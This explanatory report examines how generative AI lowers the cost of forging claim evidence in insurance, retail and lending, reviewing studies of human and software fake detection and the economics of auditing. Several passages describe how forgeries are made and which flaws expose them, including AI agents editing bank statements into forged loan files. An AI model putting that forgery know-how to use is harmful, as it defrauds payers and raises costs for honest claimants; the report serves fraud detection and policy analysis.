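# Cheap Synthetic Evidence and the Cost of Verifying Claims in Insurance, Retail and Lending

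## Claims, evidence and checks in insurance, retail and lending

Insurers, retailers and lenders pay out money based on facts they did not observe, such as that a car hit a post, a vase arrived broken or an applicant earns a certain salary. The customer sends a photo, a receipt or another document, and a person or a program decides whether to accept it. Checking the fact itself costs money, so the payer usually relies on the evidence alone. Generative AI models can now make or alter such evidence for very little money, which changes how far payers can rely on it.

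GEICO, a large American car insurer, can pay a claim for a dented door before anyone from the company has seen the car in person. According to *Easy Photo Estimate*, its guide for customers, the driver opens the claim in an app and takes ten photos, usually in about 15 minutes. The driver must also photograph the vehicle's title or registration to prove ownership. An adjuster looks at the photos, writes a repair estimate and issues the payment in as little as one business day. The driver then takes the estimate to a body shop, which contacts the adjuster if it finds more damage than the photos showed. A driver who was paid too much has no reason to contact anyone.

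### The terms

A *claim* is a request for money that rests on a fact the payer did not observe. *Evidence* is whatever the claimant submits to support it. The *payout*, t, is the amount paid on a successful claim, here $1,200. An *audit* is a costly check that goes beyond the submitted evidence, such as inspecting the car or calling whoever issued a document. For example, Amica, another American insurer, tells customers that a desk appraiser works from their photos but may decide that the car needs an in-person inspection. Examining the same photos more closely, or running software on them, is a check but not an audit, because it adds nothing from outside the file. The *audit cost*, c, is what one audit costs the payer.

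The *forging cost*, f, is what a dishonest claimant spends to produce evidence that passes a first look. The *penalty*, B, is what that claimant loses if caught, on top of the refused payout. *Synthetic evidence* is a photo, receipt or document made or altered by a generative model and offered as proof of a claim.

No insurer can afford to visit every car, so insurers look for *red flags*, which are features more common among false claims than among genuine ones. A check's *detection rate* is the share of false claims that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine claims that it flags. In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) studied a large European car insurer with an average payout of €1,284 and an audit cost of €280. They identified 13 red flags and calculated which combinations should send a claim to the investigators. The cheapest rule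 for the insurer had a detection rate of 67% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

The rule flags about 4% of genuine claims, but genuine claims far outnumber false ones. Dionne and colleagues put the share of false claims at 8%. Out of 1,000 claims, the rule would therefore flag about 54 of the 80 false ones and about 37 of the 920 genuine ones. Roughly four in ten of the customers under investigation would have done nothing wrong.

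Some people who make false claims invent a loss, and others exaggerate a real one, which is *claim inflation*. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) uses the trade's term, build-up. *Draudikai*, a November 2026 article from the Lithuanian news agency ELTA, describes some claimants who enlarge real damage in a photo and others who produce pictures of damage they never suffered. The difference affects which audit to use. A call to the other driver would expose an invented collision, but it wouldn't expose a $400 dent that looks like a $1,600 dent in the photo, because the collision did happen. To catch the exaggeration, somebody has to see the door or the repair bill.

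Many property policies have a clause that voids the whole policy if the customer makes a false statement in connection with a claim. But insurers that cannot firmly prove the fraud often pay the undisputed part of the claim and refuse the rest, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026). A claimant who inflates a real loss may therefore face a penalty, B, close to zero, even under a policy with such a clause.

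Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the field into *costly state verification*, in which the insurer can learn the truth by paying for an audit, and *costly state falsification*, in which the policyholder spends resources to keep an inflated claim from being detected. The first is mainly about c and the second mainly about f. An image generator lowers f but does not by itself lower c, which includes the cost of sending an appraiser to the car.

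### Why a photo was worth anything

A driver with a real dent can document it in 15 minutes with a phone. To claim for a dent that didn't exist, a driver used to have to damage the car, stage a collision, often with an accomplice, or alter a whole set of pictures so that they agreed with one another. ELTA quotes Edgaras Tomas Paberalis, who heads a legal team at the insurer Lietuvos draudimas, as saying that vehicle cases, including staged ones, used to dominate attempts to deceive insurers.

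That gap in cost helped payers screen out false claims. Suppose 100 people report a dent and 20 of them are lying. All 80 honest drivers can send convincing photos. If only two of the liars can do the same, 80 of the 82 people who send photos are telling the truth, so a convincing photo lets the payer be almost 98% sure of a claim. If all 20 liars can, the payer is only 80% sure, the same as without a photo. The photos may be equally sharp in both cases, but they are informative only when liars have trouble producing them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the same point about courts, elections, finance and journalism, where many procedures took shape when certain proofs were expensive to fabricate.

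The gap never stopped everyone. Without conscience, penalties or audits, a false claim pays whenever t is larger than f. If a passable forgery costs $300 in time and skill, forging evidence for a $40 refund loses money, but forging it for a $1,200 car claim is still worthwhile. Forging costs therefore protected small claims best. Audits are better suited to large claims, because a €280 inspection can make sense for a claim of €1,284 but not for one of €40. Together, forging costs and audits protected much of the range. If f drops to about a dollar, the $40 refund loses the only protection it had.

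Conscience still deters false claims. Dionne and colleagues model it as a "moral cost" that varies from person to person, and most people with no dent would not file a claim however easy forgery became. But a payer cannot observe a claimant's conscience, whereas it could once rely on forgery being a nuisance.

### The move to remote evidence

Payers relied increasingly on this cost gap in the decade before generative models narrowed it. In car insurance, the change began with the smartphone. *New Auto Claims Process Goes Digital in Allstate Mobile App* (Claims Journal, 2013) describes the launch of Allstate's QuickFoto Claim, which let some customers in ten American states settle a claim by sending pictures. Four years later, Allstate was inspecting about half of all driveable cars that way. Its president, Matt Winter, said the time to handle a claim had fallen from five to seven days to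 24 hours (Claims Journal, 2017). The company closed many of its drive-in inspection centres and needed fewer field adjusters, who had been spending much of their day driving.

Allstate kept testing the quality of its photo estimates with second reviews and some on-site visits. Snapsheet, which sells photo claims software, put the accuracy of its own photo estimates at 98.5%. Figures like that seem to measure whether the estimate correctly priced the damage in the picture, not whether the car actually had that damage. At the time, few people had much reason to question whether it did.

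The pandemic sped up the adoption of photo estimates. CollisionWeek's *CCC Reports Accelerated Growth of Photo Estimate and AI-Supported Claims* (2020) reported more than three million since 2018, based on figures from CCC, whose software insurers use to price repairs. In October 2021 CCC announced a "touchless" product that writes the estimate automatically, without an adjuster. Four national insurers were already using it, according to CollisionWeek's *CCC Launches Touchless Auto Estimates with Line Level Detail* (2021). Writing for CCC, Wood (2026) says in *Supporting Appraisers with AI-Powered Estimating* that the current version turns photos into an itemised estimate in seconds and, where the insurer's rules allow, approves it without an appraiser. LexisNexis, a data supplier to insurers, describes the final stage of automation in a white paper as a system that approves and pays a claim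 without any employee involved.

Most inspections of damaged cars are still not done from photos. Photos accounted for 26.4% of inspections on repairable American cars in 2025, according to the CCC figures in Claims Journal's *Auto Claims and Repair Becoming More Complex* (2026). Repair shops in the insurers' own networks, which can examine the car itself, handled 46.7%. But the average repair now costs between $4,500 and $5,000, so insurers still pay out a lot of money on the basis of photos.

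Returning to physical inspection would be slow as well as expensive. Barber (2019), presenting Allstate's results, said a physical re-inspection for extra damage takes two to three days, compared with 45 minutes for a decision by video link.

When a customer sends goods back, the shop can check the claim because somebody opens the parcel, but the check is often not worth the money. Hadero (2024), in *Inside ‘returnless refunds,’ where you can get your money back*, gives the example of a $20 T-shirt that might cost $30 in shipping and handling to recover. A retailer that refunds the shirt and lets the customer keep it saves money even if some of the complaints are false. CBS News' *Returns are so costly for retailers* puts the cost of taking an item back at up to 75% of its value. Roddel (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of more than 500 retail executives, 59% used refunds without return,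 up from 26% a year earlier. Sellers in Amazon's warehouse programme can switch the option on for items priced between $1 and $75, and Amazon's *Enroll in FBA Returnless Resolutions by price in the US* lists the savings as fees for processing, storage and removal. Much of this concerns goods that customers simply do not want, but when they report a defect, a photo is often the only evidence.

*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes systems on Chinese platforms that approve refund requests automatically when the price is low enough and the complaint contains certain keywords. The platform sets the rule and saves the work of settling disputes, while the merchant bears the loss when a refund is approved by mistake.

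Each retail claim is small, but the total is large. American retailers expected customers to return $849.9 billion of goods in 2025, or 15.8% of sales, according to the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025).

Lenders have always worked from documents, which used to be paper and are now files that the applicant downloads and passes on. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, note that a reviewer must often decide whether bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms are credible before any bank or employer has confirmed them. This saves the lender from making what can be many inquiries. The 47 genuine documents that Ren and colleagues collected for their experiment, more than most loans would require, came from 12 different banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers, so checking every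 document at its source would have taken a dozen separate requests for a single applicant.

Insurers saved money by skipping the adjuster's visit, retailers by not opening the parcel, and lenders by not calling the employer. Each of these checks had been, or could have been, routine. Skipping them made sense while forging evidence took effort.

### Lies before and after the contract

False evidence in an insurance or refund claim, such as an invented dent, comes after the contract. The customer has already paid the premium or bought the goods, and the insurer or retailer owes money if the claim is true. False evidence in a loan application, such as an invented salary, comes before the contract, when the lender does not yet owe anything.

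An insurer that wrongly refuses a genuine claim breaks a promise, and Debevoise lists bad-faith lawsuits and trouble with regulators among the reasons insurers hesitate to deny a claim outright. A lender that doubts a payslip can ask for more documents or decline the loan without first proving forgery. The gain from lying also differs. A false insurance claim yields t with nothing to repay, while a false loan application yields a debt. A borrower who exaggerates their income but repays on time may cost the lender nothing. The harm comes from borrowers who never meant to repay or could not afford the loan, and it shows up later as a default. That default gives the lender a late and unreliable signal that something was wrong, whereas an insurer that pays for a dent that never existed may never find out.

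Lying on an application also affects who gets a contract and at what price, because lenders that cannot tell a real income from an invented one must charge both applicants for the average risk. Insurance customers can likewise misstate their risk when they apply for a policy, and they can also misstate their losses when they claim on it. *Insurance Fraud in a Rothschild–Stiglitz World* analyses the two together by adding false claims to the standard economic model in which customers know their own risk better than the insurer does.

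### What cheap forgery leaves open

Something similar has already happened in online hiring. Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a tailored cover letter, because writing one took effort. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that produced such letters with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores on the platform, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. This favours workers with a record over newcomers. The paper found no change in overall hiring or wages, but describes that result as preliminary. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated a model of the same market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no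 information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The parallel is loose, because a cover letter is evidence of ability, while a photo of a car door is evidence of a fact that can be audited. The first question is therefore how much payers must now spend on verification, and which claims justify the spending. The second is how institutions will respond. They could audit more, get evidence directly from the bank or the repair shop, change what they pay for, or judge the customer's record instead of the claim, as the employers did. The third is about trust, mainly what an honest driver with a real dent will have to do to be believed when ten photos and 15 minutes are no longer enough.

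## The cost of faking evidence and the odds of catching it

In January 2026, lawyers at Debevoise published a photo of a car with minor damage beside a version in which an AI model had made the damage look worse. They did the same with a photo of minor water damage, and also published a fake lunch receipt and a fake identity document. They named Google's Gemini 3 as one model that can make such images. The threat to a payer depends on how cheaply an ordinary claimant can make these fakes and how often someone detects them. Researchers have tested both, mostly since late 2025, but their results go out of date within months because each new model avoids some of the mistakes that made earlier fakes detectable.

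### What the models of 2026 can produce

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the image generators available on 1 October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, Google's Nano Banana models and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. The study first appeared in April 2026, and its October revision is a review of published material that compares developers' claims with news reports and other people's tests. Developers say current models can write legible text in several languages, change one part of a photo without altering the rest, and correct a picture over several rounds of instructions. Google says Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and keeps up to five people recognisable across pictures. These are sales claims, and Wu and colleagues say that only testing on a specific task can show how reliably a model keeps a picture coherent.

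The reference images matter for car claims, where an insurer such as GEICO asks for ten photos and forged ones used to be hard to make consistent with one another. A model that works from shared references can produce consistent photos. Wu and colleagues point out that consistency is then only weak evidence that any of the photos is genuine.

A forger can generate a whole document or change a few fields on a real one. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, used OpenAI's models to generate 935 whole receipts across 159 merchant categories. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study of a later OpenAI model, GPT-Image-2, in which researchers made more than 3,000 forgeries by replacing small areas of receipts and business forms, such as the total, the date or the transaction number. The new patches matched the lighting,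 texture and formatting around them.

Loan documents usually arrive as PDF files, not photos. In October 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that AI coding agents, language models that can operate software tools, had edited such files directly. The agents replaced the holder's identity in the study's 47 genuine documents with those of three fictitious applicants, producing 134 forged files. The forgeries kept the genuine fonts, page layout, dates and balances.

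Of everything in the published tests, these packages come closest to a complete file of matching documents, but their details did not fully match. In some, an account number differed between the summary and detail pages of one statement. In others, the same applicant had different taxpayer numbers on different forms. The researchers knew about these errors but left them in, and did not test a package without them.

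Insurers may also receive complete files of fake evidence. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a report by the actuarial firm Milliman, describes criminals who use generative AI to fake photos, police reports and other evidence of crashes that never took place. Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers that somebody could also use a fake photo to make a badly damaged car look new, buy comprehensive cover and claim for the damage later. He thought this might be the larger risk in the Netherlands, where insurers often send drivers with a claim to a particular garage, which would see whether the damage was real.

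### What is still hard to fake

Identity cards have features that image generators were never built to reproduce, such as laser engraving, microtext and inks that glitter under ordinary light. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested how well publicly available models imitate them. The models created identity documents from scratch, placed an existing document in an everyday scene, replaced a portrait and added lines of text. Vinogradov then inspected the results as a document examiner would.

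Many of the results looked right from a distance, but the models had smoothed away fine security patterns, distorted letters and got the size of the card wrong. Portraits that should have looked engraved looked like grey digital photos. The models also changed areas they weren't supposed to edit. Documents generated from scratch were the worst, with unreadable text, malformed fingers and a bear on several Californian driving licences. Vinogradov concluded that the models posed a limited threat to checks that examine material and texture.

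That conclusion rests on one examiner's judgement of selected examples. The paper contains no success rates, and Vinogradov did not submit the forgeries to a working verification system. Some of the models were also several generations old. The finding about unreadable text is probably the most outdated, since *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), posted in August, reports clear progress in text rendering by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The findings about engraving and ink should hold for longer because they concern physical properties. But they help only a payer that receives a sharp image and examines it closely, and Vinogradov suspects that some verification services still rely mainly on general appearance. Most of the evidence in insurance, retail and lending doesn't have such features, since a till receipt is printed on plain paper and a pay stub may exist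 only as a digital file.

Agreement across many views is harder to assess, because the published tests mostly score one image at a time. The available evidence is a collection of individual failures. Van der Laan mentions a photo of a broken wing mirror in which a reflection showed the mirror intact. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), an audit of published statistics and cases by a company in the claims business, lists a pair of glasses with three arms, which a Norwegian insurer caught in 2026, and a Belgian picture of water damage with one window too many. Such cases show that models still make mistakes about how objects fit together, but not how often, because a fake without such a mistake would not have been listed.

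Records that a third party holds are the most durable obstacle to faking evidence. A model can write a bank statement, but it cannot add the salary payments to the bank's own ledger, and a forged repair invoice does not add a job to the garage's books. Better image quality does not change this. These records protect a payer only if it audits the claim by asking the bank or the garage.

### Which parts of the forging cost fell

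The forging cost, f, has four parts: skill, time, money and risk. The skill required has fallen the most. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, ranks forgeries by what the forger needs to know and own. Forgeries in the lowest class take little knowledge and no special tools, but they often have the wrong font, uneven spacing or a broken background. So crude forgery was always easy, but a person without skill could not previously get a good forgery. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began producing fake flight cancellations and bank transfers, The Decoder noted that convincing documents, which had required hours of expert work, now took seconds.

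Faking evidence now takes less time as well as less skill, but a claimant still has to look at the result, notice what is wrong with it and try again. Wu and colleagues observe that speed and price determine how many attempts a person can make and sort through. Money was never the main obstacle. Developers now offer cheap versions of their models for bulk use, and a model that runs on the claimant's own computer costs only hardware and electricity.

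Suppose the $300 forgery from the earlier example took seven hours of work at $40 an hour and $20 of software. If the same job now takes two minutes at the same hourly rate and a few cents of computing, it costs about $1.40. Almost all of the saving comes from labour, because software was only $20 of the original cost.

Forgers also had to learn their skill only once, so a professional could use it on hundreds of receipts, whereas a driver with one dented door could use it on only one claim. Generators should therefore make the most difference to people who would lie about a single claim, and who may be exaggerating something real. The change is smaller for professionals. Vinogradov describes underground sites that already sold cheap images of fake identity documents, and suspects that they rely on templates and conventional editing, with generative models in a minor role.

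A person who fakes evidence takes one risk in making it and another in submitting it, and the models have directly affected only the first. Making false evidence used to involve other people, such as a second driver for a staged collision or a seller of forged papers, and any of them could talk. Somebody with an image generator can work alone. A company that hosts a generator can refuse requests and keep records, but it has no such control over a model that runs on the user's own machine. The risk in submitting the evidence depends on the penalty, B, and on the chance that the payer catches the fake. Neither falls just because the picture is easier to make, but the chance of being caught does fall if the picture is also better. Because skill, time and money now add little to f, deterring people who have no scruples depends mostly on that chance.

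### How well people spot fakes

The figure most often quoted about insurance photos is that people are 50% accurate at telling real ones from fakes. It comes from Gaweda and colleagues in December 2025, although some accounts credit it to Verisk, an American insurance data company. Gaweda and colleagues found that even experienced professionals did no better than chance at recognising AI-manipulated photos of car damage. Van der Laan later described the test to the Dutch Association of Insurers. Each participant had to sort 20 images, including flat tyres, hail damage and crumpled bumpers, into real and fake. The average score in that account was 46%. Neither age nor experience with AI and fraud detection made a significant difference. Milliman's summary omits the number of participants, so the gap between 46% and 50% is hard to interpret.

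If half the pictures in such a test are fake, the score is the average of the share of fakes that people flag and the share of genuine pictures that they accept. A score of 50% therefore means that people flag genuine and fake damage at the same rate, which is no better than chance. If 2% of incoming photos were fake, only 2% of the photos flagged by an adjuster with that score would be fake.

In a Verisk survey reported by PropertyCasualty360 (2026), 58% of insurers felt confident that they could detect edited photos and videos, 43% that they could judge authenticity at scale, and 32% that they could identify a deepfake. The survey measured only their confidence and did not test whether they could spot fakes. About two-thirds said they were already using detection tools from outside suppliers, which suggests that many had bought the software without gaining much confidence in the results.

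People did equally badly with altered documents. In the GPT-Image-2 study, participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews. People did much better with receipts that Zhang and colleagues generated from scratch with OpenAI's earlier model. Thirty people each rated about 100 receipts for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or below as a vote for "fake". By that rule, participants caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real receipts.

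Both rates depend on which ratings count as "fake". If only ratings of 1 and 2 count, the same answers give a detection rate of 48.5% and a false alarm rate of 6%. If ratings up to 4 count, those rates rise to 93% and nearly 31%. Every check has a setting like this, so a buyer learns very little from an advertised detection rate without the matching false alarm rate.

People may have scored so much better on these receipts than on the altered documents because the receipts came from an older model. It may also have helped that the model generated the whole receipt, leaving flaws all over the page, while most of an altered document is genuine. The two studies can't separate these explanations, but both explanations suggest that 77% is too optimistic for the forgeries of late 2026.

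All these participants knew they were judging realism or looking for fakes, unlike loan reviewers in their usual work. Ren and colleagues hired three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing and gave each of them one of the forged packages. They asked the reviewers to review it as usual and report any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but didn't tell them that anyone had altered the files. Of the 132 judgements, 115 were "clear", and only 14 (10.6%) contained a concern that pointed to something the forgery had changed.

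All 14 cases the reviewers caught involved numbers that disagreed. They caught 9 of the 23 cases where the mismatch was within one document, but only 5 of the 78 that required comparing two documents. They found nothing in the 31 files with no mismatch. Their remarks about appearance did not help. Several reviewers complained of odd backgrounds or cropped transactions on savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands.

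Three reviewers are far too few to represent a profession, each saw a different package, and the study paid them $25 or $30 for a task of one to three hours. The study also included no genuine files, so it provides no false alarm rate. Ren and the other authors work for Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection. Ren also worked on the receipt study and the GPT-Image-2 study, so much of the evidence that people are bad at spotting fakes comes from a group with a commercial interest in the answer. Milliman's result, which comes from outside that group, also suggests that people are bad at it.

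A study described by Wu and colleagues supports the idea that a warning helps. In it, 17 radiologists read a mixture of real and synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% remarked that some of the images looked AI-generated. Once they knew, they sorted real from fake with an average accuracy of only 75%, even though the synthetic images came from a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

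In November 2025 ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, quoted one accountant who had yet to see a truly convincing AI-generated receipt. This is limited evidence, because reviewers don't know when they have been fooled. But the same article recommends giving reviewers time to step back and ask whether a claim makes sense. That fits what Ren and colleagues found, which is that their reviewers caught forgeries by comparing facts, never by looking for flaws in the picture.

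### How well software does

Milliman also tried off-the-shelf detection tools on its car photos, with mixed results. Metadata, the information about time and device that a camera stores with a photo, sometimes helped but was unreliable. More advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. Many online tools also required the insurer to upload customers' data, which raises privacy problems.

Software is better suited to checking receipts, because a program can add up the prices. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave five general-purpose AI models their 935 fake receipts and 300 genuine ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 97.2% of the fakes and 7% of the genuine receipts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 80.7% of the fakes and 2.3% of the genuine receipts. xAI's Grok 4 flagged all but one of the fakes, but also nine in ten genuine receipts. Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout missed almost nine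 in ten fakes.

The best models did well largely because the image generator drew plausible figures without calculating them, so the items often didn't add up to the subtotal. Claude reported such an error in 97% of the fakes. Zhang and colleagues expect these errors to become rarer as generators improve. They estimated that without this clue, Claude's score on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, would fall from 0.975 to 0.918. Claude could still identify fakes by implausible addresses and shops that listed the wrong sort of goods.

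Even 0.918 probably overstates how good the detector is. All the fakes came from a single generator. They were also PNG files, while the genuine receipts were JPEGs, so the detector may have picked up on the file format rather than the forgery. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, guarded against this by saving their synthetic images as JPEGs. Their September test is the most careful of the recent ones. They collected 545 photographed documents, including receipts and tickets, and 545 ordinary photos, and made synthetic versions of both with the same generators. They then ran six specialised detectors, each set to a false alarm rate of 5%.

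The best detector caught 73% of the synthetic photos but only 59% of the synthetic documents. The worst flagged about 5% of both synthetic and genuine documents, which makes it useless on documents. Results also varied with the generator. On documents, the best detector caught 95% of the images from a model that developers often use to train detectors, but only 23% of those in the hardest set. A payer can't choose which generator a claimant uses, so the average may be a poor guide to future claims.

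Fu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the blank space in documents. A photo of a street has texture nearly everywhere, while a document is mostly empty background, and the traces a generator leaves are patchy. A detector that examines only the middle of the page may therefore miss traces elsewhere. Training detectors on documents closed some of the gap.

Compression also weakens detectors. Fu and colleagues left out many older ones because an earlier benchmark had found that their accuracy dropped to almost 50% on lightly compressed JPEGs. That is a serious defect in a tool for insurance claims, since JPEG is an everyday format for photos. Scam AI likewise reports that detectors score more than 30 points lower on real-world material than on academic test sets. The score is the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item,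 so guessing would score 50. Scam AI sells detection software, but its result is consistent with what Fu and colleagues found.

To assess a claim that may be inflated, a payer needs to know which part of a picture somebody changed. If a driver has enlarged a real dent, the car and the street are genuine and only the dent's size is false. *TGIF2*, by Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, tested detectors on photos that AI had partly repainted. Tools that locate an edit worked when the rest of the photo was untouched, but struggled when the model had regenerated the entire image. Tools that recognise regenerated images could not show where the edit was. When the whole image has been regenerated, an insurer may learn that a model produced it but not whether the dent would cost $400 or $1,600 to repair.

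### What a flag is worth

How much a payer can conclude from a flag also depends on how common fakes are. VentaVid looked at 18 insurance markets and found no dataset that measures what share of claim photos are AI-generated or manipulated, so the following example is hypothetical. Of 1,000 claims, 2% rest on fake evidence, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 honest claims, so 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct.

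In general, if p is the share of fakes, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

If a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims, more than about one claim in 19 must be fake before most flags are right. If fakes stay at 2% of claims, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for nine in ten flags to be right. That is far below any false alarm rate in the tests by Zhang and colleagues or Fu and colleagues.

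The red-flag rule that Dionne and colleagues devised for a European car insurer was about 17 times as likely to flag a false claim as a genuine one, slightly worse than the hypothetical detector's ratio of 18. Yet nearly 60% of the insurer's flags were right, compared with 27% of the detector's. The difference is almost entirely because false claims were more common at the insurer. Dionne and colleagues put them at 8% of all claims, compared with 2% in the hypothetical case.

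The table shows the same calculation with rates from the published tests, for 1,000 claims with one item of evidence each, where 20 of the items are fake.

| Check | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, receipts | Zhang and colleagues | 97.2% | 7.0% | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, receipts | Zhang and colleagues | 80.7% | 2.3% | 16 | 23 | 42% |
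| GPT-5 Nano, receipts | Zhang and colleagues | 53.0% | 5.7% | 11 | 56 | 16% |
| Grok 4, receipts | Zhang and colleagues | 99.9% | 90.3% | 20 | 885 | 2% |
| People, receipts | Zhang and colleagues | 77.0% | 12.0% | 15 | 118 | 12% |
| Best specialised detector, documents | Fu and colleagues | 59.4% | 5.0% | 12 | 49 | 20% |

Claude was the most accurate model on the original test, where three-quarters of the receipts were fake. When only 2% are fake, it catches three more fakes than Gemini but also flags 46 more honest people. Which model is better depends on the costs of a missed fake and a false alarm, so accuracy on a test set of mostly fakes isn't enough to choose between them.

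Claims often contain more than one item. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine photos, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of a driver's ten genuine photos is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An insurer that investigated every claim with a flagged photo would investigate about 393 of the 980 honest claimants instead of 49. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since the ten photos show the same car and come from the same phone, so the true number should be between 49 and 393. To be sure of staying near 49, the insurer would have to lower the false alarm rate for each photo to about 0.5%, and the detector would then miss more fakes.

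Honest customers also edit their photos. In the Verisk survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 49% thought the same of cropping out unrelated background, according to PropertyCasualty360. A tool that looks for any kind of editing may correctly flag these customers' photos as edited even though their claims are honest.

A detector is still useful. In the hypothetical example, only two of the 933 unflagged claims are fake, so the payer can settle those with much more confidence than before. The 67 flagged claims are harder to handle, because rejecting them all would stop 18 fakes but also turn away 49 honest customers. If the payer audits them instead, it can find the same 18 fakes with 67 audits rather than 1,000, provided the audits are reliable.

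## When it pays to audit a claim

Dionne and colleagues used figures of €280 an audit and €1,284 a payout for a European car insurer. At those figures, auditing the 67 flagged claims in the hypothetical example above would cost €18,760 and save €23,112 on the 18 false ones. Auditing the other 933 claims as well would catch two more false claims and save another €2,568, but would cost €261,240. On these numbers, the payer should audit only the flagged claims and pay the rest. But audits also discourage people from making false claims, and this calculation leaves out that benefit. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, beginning with the case of a payer that has no red flags.

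### Contracts that need few audits

A payer needs fewer audits if its payments depend less on facts it cannot see. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, imagined two people who sign a contract before one receives an uncertain income. Only the recipient sees the income unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals it. The contract sets when an audit will take place and how much the recipient will hand over.

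Without an audit, the payment must be a fixed amount, because the recipient would otherwise report whichever income led to the smallest payment. An audit must also leave the recipient better off than paying the fixed amount, or the recipient would never ask for one. Townsend proved, under some technical conditions, that the best contract of this kind calls for an audit only when income falls below a cut-off.

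In lending, that contract is ordinary debt. For example, a lender might want €80,000 back on average from a business whose return is equally likely to be €40,000, €80,000, €120,000 or €160,000. The lender could take 80% of the return, but would then have to audit every time, because the payment always depends on what the business earned. Or it could ask for a fixed €100,000 and take everything if the business cannot pay. That also brings in €80,000 on average (€40,000, €80,000, €100,000 or €100,000), but the lender audits in only two of the four cases. The owner of a successful business gains nothing by claiming it cannot pay, since the lender would audit and find the money.

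*Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* (Villamil, 2005) explains why no contract of this kind needs fewer audits than standard debt. A lender who lets the borrower keep some money in bad years must ask for a larger fixed payment to earn the same on average. More borrowers then fail to make that payment, and each failure leads to an audit. *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) also finds that standard debt is the best contract, and that the risk of a costly bankruptcy makes businesses invest less than they would if lenders could see returns for free. These models concern a borrower who hides earnings after taking the loan, not one who invents a salary on the application, but they help explain why lenders ask so little of borrowers who pay on time.

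In insurance, the same contract has a deductible. The premium is the fixed payment, policyholders claim only for losses above the deductible, and the insurer verifies every claim. Small losses stay uninsured because verifying them costs too much. If an audit cost €280, an insurer would spend €480 to pay a €200 claim.

In practice, insurers pay most claims above the deductible on the strength of photos and paperwork, without an audit, and they pay different amounts. This would fail in a model like Townsend's because, as Boyer (2001) explains in *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, every dishonest claimant will ask for the largest amount the insurer pays without auditing. Photos made the practice workable as long as it was hard to fake a picture of a €3,000 dent.

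### How often to audit

An insurer that audits every claim also does more than deterrence requires. Lying only has to be unprofitable on average, so the insurer can save money by auditing less often, up to the point where a liar would just break even. Townsend made this argument in the same 1979 paper and acknowledged that it was a major criticism of the contracts described above. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png developed the case for random audits ten years later. As Boyer summarises their result, random audits can keep people truthful at a lower cost than certain ones. Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, found that the best contract still has a deductible when audits are random, at least for customers whose aversion to risk does not change with wealth.

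To find the lowest audit rate that works, take a claimant who has no loss, no conscience and no aversion to risk, and who can produce the evidence for free. If the payer audits a share p of claims, a false claim brings in the payout t with probability 1 − p and costs the penalty B with probability p. Lying gains nothing on average if

(1 − p)t − pB ≤ 0,

which rearranges to

p ≥ t / (t + B).

For a payout of €1,284 and a penalty of €5,000, the payer must audit at least 20.4% of claims. The €5,000 is an assumption because Dionne and colleagues do not specify a penalty, and the required audit rate depends heavily on the amount chosen.

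| Penalty (B) | Audit rate needed for a €1,284 payout | Audit cost per claim filed |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 100% | €280 |
| €500 | 72.0% | €202 |
| €1,284 | 50% | €140 |
| €5,000 | 20.4% | €57 |
| €20,000 | 6.0% | €17 |

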